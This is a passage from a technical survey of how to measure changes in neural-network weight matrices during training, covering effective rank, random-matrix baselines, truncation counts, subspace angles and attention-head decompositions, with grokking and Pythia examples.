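Stable rank depends mostly on the strongest direction, whereas effective rank gives weak directions more influence. Neither depends on the overall size of the matrix, so both are the same in the last two rows. Compared with the second row, the strong direction has doubled in one and the weak directions have halved in the other, and a falling effective rank doesn't distinguish these two changes.

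Effective rank can fall without a matrix dropping any directions. This happened in the simpler network that Mehendale and Chopra trained, which has no attention heads and a first weight matrix with 128 possible directions. The matrix's effective rank fell from 114.4 at step 20,000 to 104.0 at step 100,000. Over that period its weakest 63 directions barely changed in size, but its largest singular value nearly doubled, from 112 to 218. Plotting the singular values next to the effective rank avoids mistaking such a fall for a loss of directions.

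### Measuring one matrix at one checkpoint

The full measurement takes five steps, repeated for every matrix and every checkpoint.

1. Compute the singular values, and from them the effective and stable rank.
2. Compare them with the same matrix at step 0 and with a random matrix of the same shape and overall size.
3. Replace the matrix by its k strongest directions, leave the rest of the network unchanged, and run the test inputs. Do this for every k from 1 upward.
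4. Record the smallest k that keeps the network's outputs close to the original, together with the training step and the margin.
5. Repeat the truncation with k random directions, and repeat the whole measurement on negative controls at the same training steps.

The first two steps need only the weights and take very little compute. The truncations require running the network many times, but this still takes little compute for a one-layer model.

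Some papers apply singular value decomposition to changes in the weights instead of the weights themselves, and the results can differ. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (Xu, 2026) decomposed windows of ten successive weight updates in two-layer transformers trained on four modular operations. The ratio between neighbouring singular values at the main gap in the spectrum was about 1.4 before grokking and about 2.8 in matched runs without weight decay, which did not grok. The updates were therefore more concentrated in their leading directions in the runs that only memorized. The weights can show the reverse. On two other tasks, *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* found that the leading singular values of W_Q were nearly equal in runs without weight decay and far apart in runs that grokked. Calling training "low-rank" is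 therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the term refers to the weights or their updates.

### What a random matrix looks like

A matrix of random numbers does not have equal singular values. If its entries are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, the Marchenko–Pastur law gives the range in which nearly all its singular values fall. For a large matrix with smaller dimension m and larger dimension n, the edges of this range are

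s √n (1 − √(m/n)) and s √n (1 + √(m/n))

For a matrix the size of W_in, m is 128 and n is 512, so the singular values run from about 11.3s to 33.9s. The strongest direction of an untrained W_in is therefore already three times as strong as the weakest. For a square 128 × 128 matrix, the singular values run from about 0 to 22.6s.

The step-0 checkpoint is a good test of the law because its weights are random. *From SGD to Spectra* (2025) found an almost exact match at initialization, with no singular values above the upper edge. Later checkpoints need a baseline that grows or shrinks with the matrix's overall size, and the simpler network shows why. Its first weight matrix is 128 × 194 and starts with s = 1. The table compares its largest singular value with the upper edge for a random matrix of the same overall size, calculated from the sizes that Mehendale and Chopra report.

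| Step | Largest singular value | Upper edge, random matrix of equal size | Effective rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 25 | 25 | 114.6 |
| 20,000 | 112 | 117 | 114.4 |
| 100,000 | 218 | 170 | 104.0 |

The value of 112 is unremarkable for a random matrix of equal size, although it would look like a very strong learned direction if compared with the edge at step 0. At step 20,000 the network has fully grokked and answers every test sum correctly, yet its effective rank and largest singular value are almost indistinguishable from those of a random network here. A spectrum that looks random therefore does not show that a matrix has learned nothing. Training has changed the directions themselves, which singular values do not measure.

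Shuffling the entries of the trained matrix gives a baseline without any assumption about s. The shuffled matrix has the same entries in different places, so any difference between the two spectra comes from the arrangement. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory*, instead look for outliers in the shuffled matrix itself. They fit the Marchenko–Pastur law to its spectrum and look for values well beyond the upper edge, allowing a margin for the fluctuations that finite matrices show there. Large values that remain after shuffling often come from a few unusually large entries.

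Prakash and Martin found almost none of these survivors while their networks memorized and grokked. The survivors appeared when training continued far beyond grokking and test accuracy fell again, in an image classifier, a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition, and a model with the GPT-2 architecture. Some survivors were harmless, so they are a warning sign rather than proof of a problem. When survivors are present, the shuffled matrix no longer behaves like a random one, so shuffling gives a poor baseline for these late checkpoints.

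A poor estimate of s can produce hundreds of false signals. Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) analysed 11 pretrained models in *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* and counted every singular value above the upper edge as learned structure. They found about 1,490 such values out of 4,096 in the attention-output matrices of LLaMA-3-8B (the equivalent of W_O in the example network). Staats, Thamm and Rosenow (2024) found no significant singular values in the same type of matrix in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B, as reported in *Small Singular Values Matter*.

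Staats and colleagues estimate the noise from the variance of the matrix's own entries, while Dewage and colleagues, for a square matrix, use half the median squared singular value. For a purely random matrix, this second estimate is only about a third of the correct figure. With the standard formula for the edge, about 31% of the singular values of a random square matrix would then count as learned. Dewage and colleagues report 36% for LLaMA-3-8B, so most of their count could be noise. They describe the threshold as approximate.

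### Counting by accuracy and counting by outputs

Truncation tests whether the network uses a direction, which a spectrum cannot do. The result depends on what the researcher requires the truncated network to preserve. Mehendale and Chopra compare two criteria. The accuracy count is the smallest k that keeps 99% of test accuracy. The output count is the smallest k for which

‖f_k − f‖ ≤ 0.1 ‖f‖

where f lists the network's outputs for all test inputs, f_k lists those of the truncated network, and ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squares. For networks trained with cross-entropy, the usual loss for choosing among answers, they first subtract the mean logit from each input's logits, because adding a constant to every logit does not affect the softmax.

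The criteria differ because accuracy depends only on which output is largest. In an invented example with three possible answers, the same truncation error changes the logits of two networks.

| Network | Logits before | Logits after | Change in outputs | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Margin of 4 | 5.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 4.2, 1.3, 0.5 | 26% | still correct |
| Margin of 0.5 | 5.0, 4.5, −3.5 | 4.2, 4.8, −3.0 | 15% | now wrong |

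Neither network keeps its outputs within 10%, but the first one passes the accuracy test. If the margin grows during training, a researcher can remove more directions without changing any answer, so the accuracy-based count of directions falls even if the network depends on as many directions as before.

This happened in the simpler network. It has 128 possible directions in its first weight matrix, and the figures are averages over 15 seeds.

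| Step | Test accuracy | Accuracy count | Output count | Median margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11,000 | 67% | 119.3 | 122.4 | 0.025 |
| 12,500 | 96% | 109.5 | – | 0.105 |
| 20,000 | 100% | 64.9 | 122.3 | 0.470 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 89.1 | 127.3 | 0.611 |

The network seems to compress to half its directions just after grokking when measured by accuracy, but it never compresses when measured by outputs. An output count of about 122 is not a sign of generalization, since an untrained network has a count of 116.4 and a network trained on random labels has 123.0. The same pattern appeared in networks trained on multiplication modulo 97 and on addition modulo 113.

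The directions that the accuracy count leaves out still affect accuracy. Mehendale and Chopra added noise to the neurons' inputs, with a size equal to 30% of the signal. Accuracy fell to 92% when the noise was confined to the directions that the accuracy count includes, and to 71% when the same amount of noise was confined to the remaining directions.

The accuracy count also rises again, from 64.9 to 89.1, although test accuracy stays at 100%. This follows from the network's neurons, which square their input. If the strong directions contribute h to a neuron's input and the weak ones contribute r, the output is

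(h + r)² = h² + 2hr + r²

Removing the weak directions takes away 2hr, which grows with h even if r stays the same. Between steps 20,000 and 100,000, the strong directions grew by half and the loss from removing the weak ones roughly doubled, but the margin rose by only 30%. Keeping only the strongest 65 directions preserved 99% accuracy at step 20,000 but 58% at step 100,000.

The output count is so high in this network because of its loss function. The network is trained with squared error to output 1 for the correct answer and 0 for each of the other 96. This target contains every frequency equally. Leaving out one frequency, which takes up two of 97 components, changes the outputs by √(2/97), or about 14%, which exceeds the 10% limit. When the same network was trained with cross-entropy instead, at a learning rate of 0.01, its output count fell from about 120 around the onset to 69.6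 at the end of training.

The number of directions counted depends on the limit chosen, here 10%. For a cross-entropy network trained at a lower learning rate, the final count is 81 with a 10% limit and 99.8 with a 5% limit. The count is therefore most useful for comparing checkpoints under one fixed criterion, and its absolute value means less.

### The transformer's output count

In the transformer that Mehendale and Chopra trained, by contrast, a larger margin cannot explain the drop in the number of directions. Three thousand steps before the onset, when test accuracy was 16%, each of the four matrices they tested needed between 27 and 53 directions to keep the outputs within 10%. At the onset they needed 11 to 17, and 3,000 steps later 9 to 14. At the end of training, the output count and the accuracy count for W_in are both 13.

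The number of directions matches the method the network learns. Its embedding uses about four frequencies, each with a cosine and a sine, which gives eight directions. W_E, W_out and W_U each need about eight or nine. Similarly, Nanda and colleagues found ten directions in the output weights of a network with five frequencies.

The runs that memorized without grokking narrowed much less. The table gives the average output counts for the 29 seeds that grokked and the range for the seven that did not.

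| Matrix | Grokked, 500 steps before the onset | Grokked, 3,000 steps after the onset | Never grokked, end of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 19.9 | 8.6 | 23–38 |
| W_in | 18.3 | 13.8 | 26–37 |
| W_out | 16.7 | 9.0 | 48–69 |
| W_U | 24.2 | 8.9 | 53–83 |

W_out and W_U separate the two groups most clearly. W_in separates them less well by this measure.

Another control tests whether the strongest directions work better than any other small set. At the end of training, Mehendale and Chopra kept the number of directions given by the accuracy count, but chose them in different ways. Guessing would give about 1% accuracy.

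| Matrix | Directions kept | Strongest directions | Random choice among the matrix's own directions | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| W_E | 7.7 | 99.7% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| W_in | 13.0 | 99.8% | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| W_out | 8.7 | 99.95% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| W_U | 8.8 | 99.9% | 1.8% | 6.0% |

A random subspace consists of arbitrary directions, which need not be singular directions of the matrix. Random subspaces kept at most 12.5% of test accuracy on average, except in the simpler network, where they kept 22.7%, partly because they contained 89 of 128 directions. This control provides little information when the number of directions is close to the maximum.

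Counting directions from the singular values alone can overestimate how many the model needs. In the grokked transformer, it takes about 30 directions to capture 99% of the sum of squares of the embedding matrix W_E, but keeping only eight preserves 99% of the accuracy. The embedding still contains many weak directions that contribute little to accuracy.

Truncation also assumes that features lie along perpendicular directions, as singular directions always do. A network can represent features along directions that are not perpendicular, and truncation could then mix features or split one feature across several singular directions. The method suits modular addition well because the cosine and sine of each frequency form a nearly perpendicular pair, but no result so far shows that it works equally well on language.

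### Falls in rank that have other causes

Weight decay lowers effective rank even in a network that learns nothing. Random initial weights are spread over all directions. With the transformer's settings, the optimizer multiplies every weight by 0.999 at each step, in addition to any learning. The initial weights fade, leaving the directions that the loss has built up. How fast they fade depends on the weight decay, and the table shows the fraction that would remain.

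| Weight decay | Factor per step | Left at step 4,000 | Left at step 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.999 | 2% | practically none |
| 0.3 | 0.9997 | 30% | 0.06% |
| 0.1 | 0.9999 | 67% | 8% |

In the transformers with weight decay of 1.0, this fading alone lowered the effective rank of W_in to about 60% of its initial value, whether or not the network later grokked. Mehendale and Chopra therefore measure the fall only from step 4,000 to the end of training. Over that period, the effective rank fell by 60% on average in the runs that grokked and by 15–23% in the seven that did not.

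The choice of control also matters here, because weight decay affects the number of directions W_in uses. At step 5,000, before any network had generalized, capturing 99% of the sum of squares of W_in took 73.5 directions in the seeds that would later grok and 75 in the seed with the same settings that never did. It took 92 in runs with weight decay of 0.3 and 113 in runs with 0.1. The gap between 73.5 and 113 comes from the weight decay, so it isn't evidence that the networks about to grok were already more compact. The seeds with equal weight decay separate only later. At step 15,000, the count was 22.4 for seeds past their onset, 67.2 for seeds that had yet to reach it and 81 for the seed that never grokked.

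Other experiments also suggest that the penalty on the weights reduces the number of directions a matrix uses. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports that, on a bracket-matching task, the three largest singular values of W_Q started at 1.39, 1.36 and 1.34. By step 20,000 of a run with weight decay, the largest was 1.24 and the next was below 0.001, and most of the separation came after grokking. *Low-Rank Decay for Grokking in Scale-Invariant Transformers* (2026) replaced ordinary weight decay with a penalty on the sum of the singular values. On modular addition, the effective rank of the query and key matrices then fell from about 35 to about 3 within 500 steps, while under ordinary weight decay it stayed near 25.

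Weight decay does not fully explain low-rank solutions. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* found no low-rank solution without weight decay in networks that grok. But in networks trained on 90% of the data, also without weight decay, effective rank still fell as they generalized.

A model's architecture can fix the rank of a weight matrix in advance. In the modular-addition transformer, W_Q ended with four directions in every run, one per attention head, including the seven runs that never grokked. Only the attention from the equals sign affects the answer, and the equals sign is always the same token, so each head needs only one query vector. Training strengthens that direction and weight decay removes the others. W_K has four directions for the same reason, except in the runs with weight decay of 0.1, where part of the random initial matrix survived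 and left 18 or 19 directions. A researcher who saw only the grokked runs could mistake the four directions for a result of grokking.

Whether effective rank falls can depend on ε, a small constant that prevents division by zero in the optimizer. AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, divides each update by a running estimate of the gradient's size plus ε. Late in training, the gradients of the simpler network were so small that ε dominated the sum. Mehendale and Chopra continued three runs from step 20,000 with different values of ε.

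| ε | Effective rank at step 100,000 | Largest singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁶ | 117.8 | 85 |
| 10⁻⁸ (original setting) | 104.8 | 203 |
| 10⁻⁹ | 94.7 | 318 |

Test accuracy was 100% in every case. The late fall in effective rank in this network therefore reflects how fast the optimizer moves the weights, not a change in what the network can do. Testing whether the transformer's fall in rank contributes to grokking requires interventions such as capping the rank during training.

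### Small singular values and the Pythia checkpoints

Larger models do not always fit the assumption, made so far, that the strongest directions are the ones that matter. Truncation relies on this assumption because it always removes the weakest directions first. Staats and colleagues examined three pretrained language models, including a version of Pythia with 410 million weights, which has public checkpoints from the whole of training.

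They used the activations, the vectors that the model passes into each matrix, to test which directions carry information. For each matrix, they collected its input vectors over many tokens of text and computed their covariance matrix, which records how the coordinates vary together. Its eigenvectors are the directions along which the inputs vary independently. Staats and colleagues then took each input direction v of the weight matrix and found its best match among these eigenvectors:

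overlap of v = largest value of v · f over all eigenvectors f

An overlap of 1 means that the weight matrix has a channel dedicated to one natural direction of variation in its inputs. In 768 dimensions, the best match for an unrelated direction would typically be about 0.12. Staats and colleagues found overlaps above 0.5 in one matrix of BERT, an older language model of that width. These occurred mainly where the singular values were outside the Marchenko–Pastur range.

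In block 10 of Pythia, the strongest singular directions of every matrix overlapped with the eigenvectors after 1,000 updates, the first checkpoint examined after step 0, when there was no overlap. The overlap kept increasing for the query, key and value matrices, but later decreased for the attention-output matrix. The weakest directions of the matrix that takes the neurons' outputs back to the residual stream, the equivalent of W_out, gained significant overlap only in the later part of the 143,000 updates. Singular values can also change later than directions do, as in block 20, where strong outliers in the value matrix emerged late in training. A comparison between the middle and end of training would miss the first alignment but catch the changes in the weakest directions.

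Weak directions can carry information because a rectangular random matrix has no singular values near zero. As *SETOL* (2025) also notes, the Marchenko–Pastur law leaves a gap between zero and its lower edge. For the 128 × 512 example, that edge is 11.3s, so a singular value of 3s would be as unusual as one of 60s. To produce such a small value, training has to shrink that direction specifically, reducing its influence relative to the others. The singular values of a square random matrix range down to zero, so a small one is not unusual.

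To check that these directions matter, Staats and colleagues sorted the singular values of one type of matrix, set a group of 10% to zero in every block of Pythia and measured how much worse the model predicted text. Removing the strongest 10% made predictions much worse for every type of matrix. For the matrices before and after the neurons, the equivalents of W_in and W_out, removing the weakest 10% did more damage than removing a group from the middle. Dewage and colleagues also found evidence that below-threshold directions matter. When they removed about 220 of them at random from each rectangular value matrix of LLaMA-3-8B, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 66% to 25%, the level of guessing. They did not separate the smallest singular values from the middle ones, so the experiment does not show which of the removed directions caused the drop.

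Small singular values seem to matter most after a model has been fine-tuned on a specific task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions. Removing the 10% of directions with the smallest singular values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. Studies of transitions during fine-tuning should therefore examine small singular values as well as large ones.

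This does not contradict the results for the small transformer, where the 8 to 13 strongest directions of each matrix were enough. The grokked network solves one narrow task under strong weight decay, whereas *SETOL* argues that well-trained layers in general keep their full rank. For a model trained on text, removing the singular directions group by group is safer than removing the weakest first, since it can also detect a matrix that has learned to suppress something. The Pythia results show when the weights change but do not link those changes to any particular ability, and the detailed timing comes from one block of one model.

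## Singular vectors and which directions have changed

Suppose a matrix triples the first coordinate of its input and leaves the second unchanged, and training makes it triple the second and leave the first unchanged instead. Its singular values are 3 and 1 both before and after training, so its effective rank stays the same, but its strongest direction has turned by 90 degrees. Researchers have to compare the singular vectors to detect such a change.

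### Comparing subspaces

The most reliable comparison is between the subspaces that groups of singular vectors span.

1. Decompose the matrix at both checkpoints and keep the k strongest singular directions. For a matrix that reads from the residual stream, such as W_in or W_U, use the input directions. For one that writes to it, such as W_E or W_out, use the output directions.
2. Put the directions from the earlier checkpoint into the columns of a matrix A and those from the later one into the columns of B. Calculate AᵀB, which contains the dot product of every earlier direction with every later one.
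3. Compute the singular values of AᵀB. They lie between 0 and 1 and are the cosines of the principal angles. The first principal angle is the smallest angle between any vector in one subspace and any vector in the other. Each further angle is the smallest among vectors perpendicular to those already used.
4. Summarize the angles by the mean of their cosines, or by the projection overlap, which is the mean of their squared cosines.
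5. Compare the result with random subspaces of the same size.

Suppose the earlier subspace is the plane of the first two coordinates in three dimensions, and the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8) span the later one. The cosines are 1 and 0.6, so the planes share one direction and differ by 53 degrees in the other. The mean cosine is 0.8 and the projection overlap is 0.68.

The random baseline depends heavily on k. In 128 dimensions, Mehendale and Chopra found a mean cosine of 0.248 for random 11-dimensional subspaces and 0.773 for 89-dimensional ones. The second figure is high because any two subspaces of that size must share at least 50 dimensions. The table uses k = 89 for the first weight matrix of their simpler network and compares each checkpoint with the final one, at step 100,000.

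| Step | Effective rank | Output directions, mean cosine | Input directions, mean cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 114.6 | 0.775 | 0.608 |
| 12,500 (about the onset) | 115.9 | 0.837 | 0.723 |
| 20,000 | 114.4 | 0.925 | 0.843 |
| 50,000 | 107.0 | 0.983 | 0.967 |
| Random subspaces | – | 0.773 | 0.606 |

Between steps 0 and 20,000, the effective rank hardly changed, but the overlap of the output directions rose about two thirds of the way from the random level to a perfect overlap. Most of this increase came after the onset.

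An overlap can also fall when no direction has turned. If a matrix has singular values of 2, 1 and 0.9 and the third grows to 1.1, the third direction replaces the second among the top two, and the projection overlap drops from 1 to 0.5. It is therefore best to set k at a clear gap in the singular values, or to try many values of k. *Rotation-Preserving Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) tries many values when comparing language models before and after fine-tuning, and reports a matrix's mean principal angle for each k.

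Checkpoints from a single run share a coordinate system, so researchers can compare them directly. But the residual stream can rotate without changing the computation, so researchers should also compare neighbouring matrices at the same checkpoint. In Mehendale and Chopra's grokked transformers, the directions the attention heads write to and the directions W_in reads from had a mean cosine of 0.923, against a random baseline of 0.248. W_in's read directions overlapped with the embedding's main frequencies only at the random level (0.252), which fits the earlier finding that the neurons depend on what the heads write.

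This alignment is not a sign of grokking, however, since it was 0.839–0.947 in the runs that never grokked. It is also less regular in larger networks. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* reports that the strongest directions align slightly soon after training begins, and that the alignment then becomes more diffuse. In the transformer, the alignment was mainly between query and key matrices, which have no nonlinearity between them.

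An older method compares activations instead of weights. In 2017, Raghu and colleagues introduced singular vector canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA), which compares the outputs of two layers on the same inputs. It uses singular value decomposition to discard the weakest directions of each layer, then finds the pairs of directions whose values correlate most strongly across inputs. These correlations are again cosines of principal angles, but between subspaces of a space with one dimension per input. SVCCA can compare networks with different coordinate systems or widths. It needs many more inputs than directions, because with too few inputs any two layers correlate perfectly.

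### Singular values that are nearly equal

When singular values are close, a small change to a matrix can rotate its singular vectors a lot, so comparing them by rank across checkpoints (the strongest with the strongest, the second with the second, and so on) is unreliable. For example, the singular vectors of a matrix with 1.01 and 1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere are the coordinate axes. If training adds 0.005 to both off-diagonal entries, the matrix changes by about half a percent, but both singular vectors turn by 22.5 degrees.

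For a symmetric 2×2 matrix like this one, the angle θ follows from the off-diagonal entry b and the gap between the diagonal entries:

tan 2θ = 2b / gap

| Diagonal entries | Gap | Rotation caused by b = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 0.3° |
| 1.1 and 1 | 0.1 | 2.9° |
| 1.01 and 1 | 0.01 | 22.5° |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 45° |

The plane that the two vectors span is the same in every row. If the two singular values are exactly equal, any perpendicular pair in that plane gives a valid decomposition, so the individual vectors are not uniquely defined. When the gaps between singular values are no larger than the change in the matrix, a researcher should therefore group them and compare the subspace that their vectors span. For example, the three leading singular values of W_Q in the bracket-matching network were nearly equal at step 0, so their order and individual directions at that step mean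 little.

Principal angles avoid the problem only if researchers treat them as angles between subspaces. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (2025), which compares language models before and after fine-tuning, instead describes them as the tilt between corresponding singular vectors. In the example above, both principal angles are 0 even though each singular vector has turned by 22.5 degrees.

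Singular vectors also have no fixed sign, since negating both u and v leaves their product unchanged. Comparisons of single vectors should therefore use the absolute value of the cosine. The sign does matter when interpreting a direction. *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) treats the two ends of each singular vector as separate features, which doubles the number of features to explain.

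### Networks from different seeds

Two networks trained from different seeds can learn similar things and still look unrelated when their weights are compared. Mehendale and Chopra compared the 60 strongest input directions of the simpler network's first matrix across all 105 pairs of 15 seeds. The mean cosine was 0.466, slightly below the 0.487 for random subspaces. Each network spread its weights over most of the 48 available frequencies, but the strongest frequencies, and therefore the 60 strongest directions, differed from seed to seed.

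Mehendale and Chopra then tested whether the final layer of one network, B, could use the neuron outputs of another network, A. Z_A and Z_B contain the two networks' neuron outputs on A's training inputs, with one row per input. They computed the rotation R, with reflections allowed, that makes Z_A R as close as possible to Z_B. This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem, which can be solved with singular value decomposition. If Z_AᵀZ_B = UΣVᵀ, then R = UVᵀ. They applied R to A's neuron outputs on A's test inputs and passed the result to B's final layer.

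| Network A | Map | Accuracy with B's final layer |
|---|---|---|
| Grokked, other seed | fitted rotation | 95.8% |
| Grokked, other seed | none | 1.0% |
| Grokked, other seed | random rotation | 0.9% |
| Untrained | fitted rotation | 0.6% |
| Trained on random labels | fitted rotation | 0.7% |
| Grokked on multiplication | fitted rotation | 1.4% |

Random guessing gives about 1% accuracy. The controls show that the rotation alone cannot create the ability, so the two grokked networks must represent the sum in related ways. Mehendale and Chopra conclude that networks trained from different seeds share the same task-relevant representation in different orientations.

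Another of their measurements limits this conclusion. Linear centred kernel alignment (CKA) is a similarity score that equals 1 when two sets of activations differ only by a rotation. It was 0.096 between grokked seeds, lower than the 0.142 between two untrained networks. Most of the variation in the neuron outputs is therefore not shared, and the 95.8% reflects a smaller part that the final layer can use. Accuracy is also a lenient criterion, as the truncation results showed.

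Rotations are useful for comparing seeds, but checkpoints of one run already share their neurons, and fitting a rotation between them can reduce decoding accuracy. The final layer at step 100,000 decoded the same network's step-10,000 neuron outputs with 36% accuracy when applied directly, about the whole network's accuracy at step 10,000, and with 25% after a fitted rotation.

### The two matrices of an attention head

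W_Q and W_K should not be analysed separately, because the attention score depends only on their product. Doubling W_Q and halving W_K changes the singular values of both matrices but leaves every score the same. In the notation of the one-layer transformer, the score between a query position and a key position is

x_queryᵀ (W_QᵀW_K) x_key = σ₁ (u₁ · x_query)(v₁ · x_key) + σ₂ (u₂ · x_query)(v₂ · x_key) + …

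where the σ, u and v come from the singular value decomposition of the query-key matrix, W_QᵀW_K. Each term is large when the query position contains u and the key position contains v. Suppose that the singular values are 3 and 1, the query vector has components 2 and 1 along u₁ and u₂, and the key vector has components 1 and −2 along v₁ and v₂. The terms are 6 and −2, and the score is 4.

Each singular component of the output-value matrix, W_O W_V, reads one direction v from the attended position and writes one direction u at the current position. Multiplying u by W_U shows which tokens u makes more or less likely. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) similarly converts singular vectors into tokens to investigate individual heads in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B.

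In the modular-addition transformer, where each head needs only one query vector, the query-key matrix has a single relevant channel. Larger models have more.

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, decomposed the query-key matrices of GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 heads. Each matrix has at most 64 singular directions. They used 256 prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary". For each head that put more than half of its attention on one token, they calculated how much each direction contributed to the attention score. They discarded the largest set of contributions that added up to zero or less and treated the rest as the signal. The signal usually contained 20 directions or fewer, and often 2 or 3.

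The rule produces part of this sparsity. If the contributions are 3, 2, 1, −1, −1 and −2, the rule keeps only the first, although the contributions are not concentrated in one direction. The reuse of directions across prompts is better evidence. One head that attends to the previous token relied mainly on a single direction, and a head that suppresses the repeated name consistently used about six. A head that detects duplicate tokens used many, as expected, because it has to compare whole tokens. When Franco and Crovella removed the signals between heads, the model's preference for the correct name usually fell. It rose when they amplified the signals. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) has since refined the selection of directions by estimating how much each candidate contributes to the attention and removing the unimportant ones one at a time.

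Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025), in *Beyond Components*, used an optimizer to choose the directions. They decomposed the query-key and output-value matrices of every head in GPT-2 small, along with the matrices before and after the neurons, and multiplied each singular value by a mask between 0 and 1. They then trained the masks to be as small as possible while keeping the model's predictions close to the original. On the same name-completion task, keeping about 9% of the directions gave 70% accuracy, compared with 79% for the full model. On a number-comparison task, the reduced model kept about 5% of the directions but agreed with the full model's answers only 33% of the time, so the claim that pruning has little effect doesn't hold for every task.

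Ahmad and colleagues looked more closely at head 6 in layer 9, a name-mover head, which copies a name from earlier in the prompt into the prediction. Its strongest direction responds to the first token of a text. The 7th separates names from words for actions, with average values of +3.5 and −4.4 respectively. The 28th responds to names, often more strongly at the first mention. The head therefore seems to do several things, and keeping only its few strongest directions would have removed the 28th. These labels are less reliable where neighbouring singular values are close together, and Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their masks don't prove what each direction causes.

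### Following a head through training

No published work as of October 2026 appears to have applied either method across training checkpoints. The closest studies track something simpler. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) measures the cosine similarity of each whole W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O matrix between consecutive checkpoints of a 12-layer model. This shows when a matrix changes, but not which of its directions change. *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens* (2026) compares individual heads in Pythia-1.4B with features predicted from the first steps of gradient descent. Heads diverged from one another faster in layer 13 than in layers 2 and 24. *Flag Varieties* (2026) conjectures that, in trained models, the subspaces from which different heads read their queries overlap more than random subspaces do. It leaves to future work whether this overlap grows during training.

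Before the transition, a head may not put half of its attention on any relevant token, so Franco and Crovella's selection rule would leave nothing to analyse. To study the transition with their method, a researcher would have to fix the prompts and token pairs in advance and calculate the contributions at every checkpoint, whether or not the head attends between those tokens.

Matching directions between checkpoints is the second difficulty. One solution is to take the channels u and v from the final checkpoint and measure their strength in the earlier matrix W_t:

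strength at step t = uᵀ W_t v

At the final checkpoint, this strength equals the singular value. In the example at the start of this section, where the tripled coordinate changes from the first to the second, the final matrix's strongest channel has a strength of 1 in the earlier matrix and 3 in the final one. The measure misses channels that disappeared during training, but repeating it with the earlier checkpoint's channels can find them.

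The researcher would have to train a new set of masks at every checkpoint with the same penalty, and repeat the training with several seeds to see how much the selected directions vary by chance. The training target would also have to be chosen carefully, because Ahmad and colleagues train the masks to reproduce the model's own predictions, and masks trained this way before the transition would identify the directions that produce its wrong answers. Both methods would need the same measurements on a negative control. GPT-2 small would be hard to use because its original release, unlike Pythia's, does not include training checkpoints.

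### Mechanisms that are not perpendicular

Like truncation, all of these methods assume that the separate mechanisms in a matrix use perpendicular directions. Suppose a matrix contains two mechanisms of strength 1. One reads (1, 0) and writes (1, 0), and the other reads (0.6, 0.8) and writes (0, 1). The rows of the matrix are the two input directions, which are not perpendicular. Its singular values are 1.26 and 0.63, and its output singular directions are (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71), so each singular direction mixes the two mechanisms equally.

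If training doubles the second mechanism and leaves the first alone, both singular values change, to 2.10 and 0.76, and the output directions turn by about 26 degrees. A researcher who compared singular directions would wrongly conclude that everything in the matrix had reorganized. Singular vectors can match several features only if the features are nearly perpendicular. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) proves conditions under which this match occurs in attention heads and finds signs of it in GPT-2 and Pythia. Assuming a match is therefore reasonable for some heads, but a match isn't guaranteed for any particular one.

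*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), by Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, drops the assumption. It also writes a weight matrix as a sum of input-output pairs, called subcomponents, but the directions need not be perpendicular, and the researcher chooses how many there are. An optimizer finds them by balancing these requirements:

- The subcomponents must add up to the original matrix.
- For each input, a small auxiliary network gives every subcomponent an importance g between 0 and 1, and the sum of these importances should be as small as possible.
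- When each subcomponent is multiplied by a random number between its g and 1, the model's output should stay the same.

A subcomponent with g near 0 is unimportant, so it can be kept, removed or partly removed without affecting the output, while one with g = 1 must stay. Subcomponents that are always important together can be parts of one larger mechanism.

Christensen and Smith (2025), in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, applied the method to a two-layer transformer with one head per layer, trained on a task that requires an induction head. A marker token appears twice, and the model has to repeat the token that followed its first appearance. The decomposition needed one subcomponent for each query and key matrix and for the first layer's value matrix, and 11 for the second layer's value matrix, which has to distinguish 128 possible tokens. The important subcomponents appeared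 at the expected positions and were fewer than in a decomposition built from singular directions. The decomposed model reproduced the output almost exactly, but its first-layer attention differed noticeably from the original's, so a close match in the output does not guarantee that every intermediate step matches.

The approach now extends to language models. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) adds a component for whatever the subcomponents fail to reproduce in each matrix, so the parts always add up to the original weights. The main drawback for studying a transition is that each checkpoint needs its own optimization, while singular value decomposition is a standard calculation. Two checkpoints could also yield different subcomponents because their optimizations went differently. Decomposing the same checkpoint several times would show how large that effect is.

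## Neuron activations and which neurons change role

Neurons, unlike singular directions, need no matching between the checkpoints of a run, because neuron 17 occupies the same row of W_in and the same column of W_out at step 1,000 and at step 22,000. Training can change which inputs a neuron responds to and how much the network's answers depend on it. Either change can happen without the other, so both need measuring.

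### Measuring neurons at every checkpoint

1. Choose a set of inputs and keep it the same for every checkpoint. It should include inputs on which the network's behaviour changes and some on which it does not.
2. Run every checkpoint on this set and record each neuron's activation, its output after the ReLU, at the position where the network gives its answer.
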